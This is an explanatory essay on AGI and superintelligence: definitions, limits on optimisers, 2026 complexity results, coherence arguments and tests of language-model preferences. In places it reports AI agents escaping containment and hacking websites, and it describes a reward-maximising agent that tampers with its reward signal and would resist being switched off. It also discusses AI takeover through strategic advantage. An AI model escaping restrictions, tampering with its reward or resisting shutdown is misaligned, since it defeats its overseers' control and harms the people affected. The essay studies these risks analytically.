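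Genewein and colleagues considered another definition but kept the version with the date. Under the alternative, a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This could be a much higher bar, because people working with advanced AI may be far more capable than people without it. They also worried that readers would conclude that people had become obsolete, even though people would still have to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile.

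The threshold is vague. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, "well-coordinated" describes an ideal that few organisations reach, and no list specifies which tasks count towards "virtually all". Nobody can run the experiment either, because today's experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010.

Historical records offer a rough substitute. OpenAI reports that one of its internal models found a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. Such a proof is good evidence that AI can outperform a whole research field on one problem, but the threshold covers virtually every domain.

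### Whether people are general

All these definitions treat human ability as the standard for general intelligence. Yann LeCun and co-authors deny that human intelligence is general at all, while Demis Hassabis says it is, because a brain with enough resources could in theory learn anything computable.

A counting argument supports LeCun. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ten-by-ten images made of black and white squares. A rule for sorting them into two groups can put each image in either group, so there are about 2 to the power 10³⁰ possible rules. If 10¹⁶ bits could fully describe a brain, there could be at most 2 to the power 10¹⁶ different brains. People could therefore learn only a vanishingly small share of the rules.

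However, nearly all of those rules have no pattern, and no finite machine could learn more than a tiny share of them either. Hassabis can also point out that a patient person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but a cheap computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, including any learning program. We therefore learn little from Hassabis's standard about how capable a system is with the resources it actually has.

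Majumdar makes a related objection to "human-level intelligence", calling it a sociological comparison because people differ so much and have no standard set of tasks or tools. That is true, but such comparisons can still be useful. Horses also differ, yet engineers made horsepower an exact unit by agreeing on a number. Researchers could similarly agree on a sample of people, a list of tasks and a set of permitted tools. The resulting threshold would be a convention, with no special importance in nature. Goertzel accepts this, telling Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, "The human level is an arbitrary point".

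LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid the word "general", but it does not rule out comparing machines with people. It also implies that a machine could be extremely useful without matching people at everything they do.

### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and compares Astra with criteria that researchers had already published.

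Astra meets some definitions easily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, a system can be general and still do many things badly. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, is another easy test. AGI Society supports this with evidence from earlier GPT models.

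The consultancy Forrester had published its own definition 13 months earlier. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the first of four stages, which requires a system to clarify its goals by talking with the user. Forrester says that current models do this unreliably and cannot adapt to someone's preferences over months, as a colleague would.

By other definitions, Astra is not an AGI. It has no body, so it cannot take the coffee test by itself. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need and use far less computing power. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. This judgement is harder to test than the others because he is comparing Astra's work with his own.

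The evidence is incomplete for several of the main definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra, and Morris and colleagues left others to develop the benchmark for their levels. The results that AGI Society lists do not measure whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. Before Astra's release, Todd judged in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI clearly did not meet a similar standard, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

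Astra's results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Without human scores for comparison, we can't tell from these percentages whether Astra is above or below human level at each kind of task.

AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, but not about whether Astra is an AGI. If OpenAI connected the two models so that one could call the other, Burnell and colleagues could reasonably test them as one system.

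Morris and colleagues classify Agüera y Arcas's version of AGI as Emerging and OpenAI's as Exceptional, three levels higher on their scale. Brockman and Huang could have meant either version, or something in between.

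## Judging the step from an ideal agent to godlike power

Some arguments about superintelligence go from the definition of an ideal agent to the prediction of a godlike optimiser, a machine that could achieve almost any goal. That step needs four premises:

1. Mathematics defines a best possible agent.
2. Real systems can come close to it.
3. A higher score means more success in our world.
4. Enough success amounts to nearly unlimited power.

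The theory of AIXI supports the first premise, once someone has chosen a universal machine and a way to discount rewards. It supports the second only weakly. Computable policies can score as close to AIXI as we like, but the proof relies on a lookup table that nobody could fill in.

No theorem supports the third premise, because the score is an average over environments and a high average doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular one. In the example with three environments, policy C had a higher score than policy B but earned 0.2 in the 2-bit environment, where B earned 0.9. If our world were that environment, C would do worse than B here. A defender can argue that an agent with a high score must be good at learning, and that our world rewards learning. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from our world.

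The fourth premise has no mathematical support. Even the best possible agent can achieve only what its environment allows. AIXI cannot guess more than half the tosses of a fair coin on average, and a perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old. Chess leaves far more room above human level. The argument therefore depends on how far an agent could exceed human performance in the tasks that bring power, and on the resources it would need to do so.

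### What more search and better measurements buy

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every line of play must examine about 35 times as many positions for each extra move it looks ahead. Since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, each millionfold increase in computing power lets the program look only about four moves further, two for each player.

Weather forecasts have a similar problem. If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise keeps a forecast useful for about 20 more days, because the errors return to their old size after about ten doublings. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however good the instruments.

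The two limits have different causes. The limit in chess comes from checking every position, and better methods avoid much of it. With alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. In the best case, the program examines only about the square root of the original number of positions, so the same million-fold increase adds nearly eight moves instead of four. Learned judgement helps even more. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

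Genewein and colleagues say more generally that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. The poor returns to brute force are weak evidence of a ceiling on AI, because AI developers do not rely on brute force and AI systems can help find better methods.

In the weather example, a better model can make better use of the recorded information, but no method can recover what the instruments never recorded. However, an agent may not need a long forecast. A cyclist cannot predict the bicycle's wobbles a minute ahead, but stays upright by correcting each one as it starts. Unpredictability mainly hurts an agent that must commit to a plan in advance or has no way to push the system back on course.

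### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies take time unless a simulation can replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials |
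| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and some things go unobserved |
| Complexity | Some problems take too much computation in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can solve the halting problem |

No computer can solve the halting problem, so the last row rules out a literally godlike optimiser. But few goals that matter to people require solving anything like the halting problem.

Physical limits allow far more computation than today's chips can do, but still not enough to make brute-force search practical. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could in principle erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. If examining a chess position took only one erasure, the data centre could search every line of play to a depth of about 24 moves (12 for each player) in a year, but many games last longer than that.

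*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues from physics that any real agent has finite memory, computing speed and bandwidth, so it cannot hold a complete copy of the world and has to work with a simplified model.

Waiting for experiments is a more immediate problem. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that where tests are cheap and fast, massive trial and error would work and extra intelligence would add little. But in many physical fields, tests are slow and expensive. Running many at once only partly helps, because later experiments build on the results of earlier ones.

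Suppose a new drug needs five successive two-year trials, with a year of thought before each, for a total of 15 years. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need ten. If it also thought better, it might design two trials that settle as much as the original five, and finish in four years. The dispute is about how far good reasoning can replace experiments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, made an extreme claim in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He wrote that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Solomonoff's method gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame. But Einstein's and Newton's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth differ by only about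 one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The reasoner would need other evidence, such as precise records of Mercury's orbit, to find out which theory was right.

Genewein and colleagues warn that their list does not show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The limits rule out omnipotence, but not a machine far more capable than any person or organisation.

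### Complexity after the proofs of 2026

Critics of the godlike picture often say that planning, scheduling and design involve problems that no computer can solve efficiently. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which would rule out such a method, but nobody has proved it.

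The usual reply is that a good approximation will do. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, limits that reply. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz explains the conjecture in a talk abstract reprinted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). It concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. Even if some choice of numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find a choice that satisfies 1% of them.

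It follows, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two tables to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A known fast method always separates at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best seating would. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee 88%.

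That guarantee has to hold for every possible guest list, including one deliberately designed to be difficult. On most real lists, a fast program might come within 1% of the best seating or find it exactly. OpenAI's proof strengthens the case that fast programs can't even approximate the best seating for some worst-case lists, but it has little bearing on typical ones.

Another result from the same month removed a supposed limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

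Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted this. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input, in an output of 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler proof a month later, worked out with extensive help from ChatGPT.

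The refutation is a good reason not to treat an unproved limit as a fact about what superintelligence could do, but it has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions). That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

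The new algorithm also doesn't speed up solving some other famous problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

Programs that learn from their dead ends already solve many industrial versions of 3-SAT and related problems with huge numbers of variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them. He also asks what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do. Codes are an exception because their designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. Computational complexity therefore protects us best when a defender designs the problem, and much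 less when an AI system is doing an ordinary task such as planning a delivery route.

AI has also proved limits that no future method can overcome. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. For large enough matrices, this means that doubling their width multiplies the minimum work by about 4.8. With the method taught in school, it multiplies the work by 8, so the limit still leaves a lot of room to improve on that method.

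### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Calling machines "more intelligent" assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), published on his website, The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly calls this the most common misconception about AI. He objects to graphs that place animals, ordinary people and geniuses along one line, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He adds that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds, that cost will limit attempts to copy human thinking in other materials, that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

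The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection when he debated AI with Aaronson in 2022. New Savanna (2022), a blog that covered the exchange, reports that Pinker asked for the specific mechanisms behind superintelligence and compared the idea to a "superpower". Someone can group flight, X-ray vision and great strength together as a superpower without showing that any body could have them all. The objection applies well to AIXI, because its definition specifies exactly how well the agent performs but gives no mechanism that anyone could build.

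*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends an informal definition very close to Legg and Hutter's, but argues that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices. The Legg–Hutter score depends on which universal machine is chosen, which is evidence for that view.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. One reason to agree is that we can sometimes rank two agents without combining their abilities into one number. Policy C outranked policy A whatever the weights, and a machine that was better than people at everything would likewise be smarter than people on any reasonable scale. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

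Kelly's objection works better against claims about uneven systems, and every current system is uneven. But an uneven system could still be dangerous. An AI that was very bad at folding laundry could do great harm if it was far better than people at finding flaws in software.

Genewein and colleagues offer the kind of mechanism Pinker wanted. If developers had one AI at human level, they could run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person, and the copies could share what they learned almost instantly. This would require no mysterious new ability, but nobody yet knows how well so many similar agents would work together, and they might all make the same mistakes.

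Aaronson now argues mainly from what AI has already done. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls the warning signs that sceptical computer scientists would have asked for 20 years earlier, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving one of the Clay Millennium Problems. He says that both have happened. Fortnow likewise admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from checking his informal proofs, and did not imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

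These events are strong evidence that AI can far surpass humans in some demanding fields. They are weaker evidence about fields where answers are hard to check. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, so a model can attempt a problem many times until a proof passes. Nobody can check a new economic policy that way. Aaronson hopes that the current upheaval will turn out to be "merely" a singularity for hard mathematical problems.

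### One general improvement or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky he disputed that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thinks that "intelligence" is mostly an average over many abilities, and that these abilities improve through many separate tools, tricks and pieces of knowledge. In a 2011 blog post he compared the intelligence explosion to a "betterness explosion". People improve cars, crops and schools in different ways, and nobody expects one team to discover a theory of betterness that suddenly improves everything.

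Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human brain. It resembles a chimpanzee's in most respects, and evolution had no chance to prepare our ancestors for algebra or space travel. Yet fairly modest biological changes let people learn both. A general improvement in machines might similarly broaden what they can learn.

Recent evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Developers now use the same general kind of model to write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, which fits Yudkowsky's view that general methods matter. But Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, as Hanson would expect. The leading companies also remain close together. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ETH within weeks of each other, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they released proofs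 of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. This is hard to reconcile with one project being far ahead of the others, though it does not rule out a larger lead later.

Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what people can do is stored outside their heads in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that people with very high IQ scores rarely achieve extraordinary things, because their circumstances hold them back. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve much less than believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

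In a reply that year, Yudkowsky argued that brains matter too. A chimpanzee raised in a human family has access to books but never learns to read them. Language models also start with much of what Chollet says a lone genius lacks, since they learn from a large share of what people have written and can use existing software. Chollet's objection applies more strongly to things that text can't supply, such as laboratories, factories and other people's trust.

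### Whether research keeps paying

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that the slowest step in a process limits the whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they say that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption.

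Believers in rapid progress answer that AI can also supply the extra researchers. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into it divided by its difficulty, so everything depends on which grows faster. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, that each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. There are two possibilities:

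- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though physical limits would intervene.
- If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI keeps improving.

The dividing line in this example is a factor of two. Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder is therefore inconclusive, because the difficulty might grow more slowly than the supply of research. Chip research needed only about 7% more researchers each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. But nobody has shown that extra computing power can replace researchers at a fixed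 rate, and spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long.

Limited hardware could also slow software progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the computing power available when AI reaches human level with the amount it would need at that point. In the paper's scenarios, progress is unhindered with eight times the required amount. With only twice that amount, the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes longer, and with three quarters of it, AGI is delayed as well. These ratios are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

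Falling costs can spread an ability widely even if the best systems stop improving. Aaronson says OpenAI used at least about $15 million of computing to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. If that continued for six years, the same computation would cost less than $4,000, and thousands of research groups could afford work that only a few companies can pay for now.

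### Power without omnipotence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the last premise most directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago but far more power, because of better tools, knowledge and institutions. A very intelligent machine likewise has only the power it can obtain, and people can restrict its access to money, weapons and infrastructure.

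Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some tasks to leave little room to improve on human performance. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On this view, chance and other people's resistance limit what even the best forecaster or persuader can do.

The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but people may not keep the two apart. Companies can make money by giving AI agents access to bank accounts, computer networks and laboratories. Some agents have already escaped their developers' restrictions, as the break-ins Aaronson mentions show. People therefore have to keep succeeding at limiting the power of capable systems.

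Bostrom and Yudkowsky can also make their argument without a godlike optimiser. Bostrom calls the danger a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one party to dominate the world. He compares our possible situation with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People gained that power without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead or solve every scheduling problem.

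A modest advantage can be decisive if it applies repeatedly. Suppose two players start with 20 chips each and bet one chip per round until one of them has all 40. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins the game about 98% of the time.

This weaker argument is much more credible than the original because the physical and logical limits hardly affect it. It no longer depends on AIXI, but it does require a lasting lead, contests that the weaker side cannot avoid, and an AI system that would use its lead against people or on behalf of a few of them. Whether such a system would pursue one goal of its own is a separate question.

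Critics can contest each of these requirements. In the game with chips, the weaker player could stop playing, copy the other's methods or team up with other players. People would also have their own AI. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence compares a machine with experts who have only the technology of 2010, so a system could pass it easily and still have no lead over people using an equally good rival system.

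## Judging whether a very capable system would be an optimiser

AIXI always seeks the highest expected reward because Hutter defined it that way, so its behaviour can't show that capable systems in general pursue a single goal. A system can pursue one goal reliably with almost no ability, as a thermostat does, and a good librarian can help thousands of readers with unrelated projects without having an overall goal. The prediction that a very capable AI would be an optimiser therefore needs a separate argument, and the best-known one comes from the theory of rational choice.

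### Consistent preferences and money pumps

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for consistent preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give four:

- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries to the other, or is indifferent between them.
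- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, let A have a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A (with C otherwise), B has a utility of 0.7.

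A money pump shows what can happen to an agent that breaks these rules. Suppose an agent prefers a painting to a sculpture, the sculpture to a rug, and the rug to the painting, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with the rug. A dealer trades it the sculpture for the rug and $1, then the painting for the sculpture and $1, then the rug for the painting and $1. The agent has its rug back but is $3 poorer, and 100 such rounds would cost it $300.

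Some writers on AI risk conclude that a very capable agent would get rid of such inconsistencies and end up maximising expected utility.

### Whether consistency makes an agent an optimiser

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that this conclusion has very little content, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of behaviour.

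The money pump argument has a similar gap. An agent that enjoys swapping things may consider $3 a fair price for three swaps. To call the loss a mistake, we have to assume the agent cares about its money and what it ends up owning.

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that already cares somewhat about certain outcomes gets less of them when its choices are inconsistent, so it has a reason to become more consistent. This is plausible, but it applies only to an agent that already has something like goals and can change how it makes decisions.

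Another reply is to ask how simple the utility function is. The twitching robot's function has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the behaviour and can't predict the next twitch. "Win at chess" is short and predicts a chess program's moves in new positions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe an earlier measure of this kind, which rates a system as goal-directed if some utility function predicts its behaviour well. This gives "optimiser" a meaning that excludes the twitching robot. But no theorem implies that a capable system's utility function will be simple, so we have to test real systems to find out.

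In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges a different step, arguing that an agent can avoid money pumps without having complete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a $100 train voucher to a $99 one, but has no preference between a day off and either voucher. This isn't indifference, because if the agent thought the day off exactly as good as the $100 voucher, it would prefer the day off to the $99 voucher.

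A dealer could try to swap the $100 voucher for the day off, and then the day off for the $99 voucher, which would leave the agent $1 worse off. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then refuses the $99 voucher and keeps the day off, so the dealer can't exploit it even though no single utility function represents its preferences.

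A commenter on the post replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, but this is mainly a dispute about a name. A more substantial reply is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the $100 voucher, it acts as if it preferred the day off to the $99 voucher. Over a long life, it might behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences. However, those preferences would depend on the order of its offers, so we couldn't predict them from its design.

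### When one number can express a goal

In the Legg–Hutter score, every task consists of collecting reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's broader "reward hypothesis" is that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true.

If a goal meets the four conditions above, some reward can express it, as long as the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is the change in utility from that step. Suppose we want a robot to bring one cup of coffee but not two, so we give one cup a utility of 1 and either zero or two cups a utility of 0. The first delivery then earns a reward of 1, and the second earns −1.

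Many AI systems use a simpler reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists only if the goal meets a fifth condition. The condition is that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories may weaken the agent's preference between them but must never reverse it.

The coffee goal fails this condition if the robot can't see whether it has already brought a cup. One delivery is better than none, but if we add a delivery to the start of each history, we are comparing two deliveries with one, and two is worse. Every delivery looks the same to the robot, so if one earns a reward of 1, two can't earn less. The designer can fix this by letting the robot see whether the person already has coffee. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) had already proved that this simpler kind of reward can't express some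 tasks, and gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists.

AIXI can represent the coffee goal because its environments can base rewards on the whole history. The preferences of a person who cannot compare justice with mercy are harder to represent because they are incomplete. Even when a reward could express a goal, this doesn't show that a trained AI system has such a goal.

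### The delusion box

An agent that maximises reward also has a reason to tamper with the reward signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this problem in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box, and the agent can reprogram the box to show it anything. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents modelled on AIXI:

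- A reward-seeking agent makes the box show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to observe certain things, makes the box display them.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to guess its next observation, makes the box produce an easy sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box because it learns little from signals it wrote itself.

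If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, Ring and Orseau's calculation implies that it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

The agent then gets the highest possible reward without improving anything else. A cleaning robot could similarly hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. An agent can therefore maximise a signal perfectly without achieving what the designer wanted the signal to measure, and without changing the world much.

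Such an agent could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change the agent's code. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival, because the box guarantees full reward as long as the agent's code stays intact. The agent might therefore resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes to solve this by basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The cleaning robot would then know that the floor behind the photograph was still dirty. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. It might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

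A trained neural network might not use the box. AIXI chooses actions by predicting their rewards, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward during training. The resulting network may pursue reward, something that usually accompanied reward, or no single goal.

### Drexler's services and Goertzel's open-ended intelligence

The researcher Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people who study superintelligence have modelled it on an idealised human decision maker. He instead expects a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and programming, that together could do everything we expect from a general AI, including developing new AI services. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he said that agents in this picture "are not central, they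 are products".

The usual reply is that customers want agents. A program that completes a project saves more work than one that answers questions about it, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016. Companies increasingly use language models as autonomous agents, which supports this reply. Drexler was right that one general system can serve many unrelated purposes, but agents have become a more important product than his account suggests. A collection of services can also pursue a goal together, as a company's departments pursue profit.

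Ben Goertzel objects that a fixed goal is a poor model of intelligence. His 2015 essay on superintelligence draws on David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence". They describe intelligence as a process in which a system forms and revises its own goals as it interacts with its surroundings. A child, for example, grows into an adult with aims that the child couldn't have understood. Goertzel therefore thinks that a superintelligence permanently devoted to a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, is unlikely to develop in practice.

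Open-ended intelligence may describe people better than AIXI does, but it has no score or test. It also offers limited reassurance, because a system that keeps changing its goals might adopt harmful ones, or do serious damage while pursuing a goal it would later have dropped.

### Two meanings of intelligence

A common argument that AI could cause a catastrophe combines two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims.

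According to "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", the claim that a superintelligent system would escape human control requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A system with general intelligence might reject a foolish goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might keep it, but then we need another reason to think that the system would escape human control. The Legg–Hutter score measures instrumental intelligence, because the environment supplies the goal.

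One reply is that instrumental skill could be enough. A system can persuade people, find flaws in software and acquire money in pursuit of its goals without reflecting on whether those goals are good. Another reply is that a system can understand an argument against its goal without giving the goal up. A loving parent would refuse a pill that stopped them caring about their children, even if they understood how it worked.

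The parent refuses because they judge the pill by what they care about now. If an AI system also judged every change by its current goal, it would usually keep that goal. But this reply works only if the system is already something like an optimiser, with a stable goal that it uses to judge its options. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

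### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to test whether trained models have stable goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked them to answer "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, allowing for some random variation.

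The larger models were more consistent. For the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, while random choices would produce cycles in 25%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

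Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems that become more coherent with scale. Later studies make this less certain. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the outcomes from Mazeika's study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

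Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed. The best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Larger models weren't always more consistent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%.

The test is strict because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. The choices mostly moved in the right direction, and the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. The results therefore show that the models' preferences were imperfect but not random.

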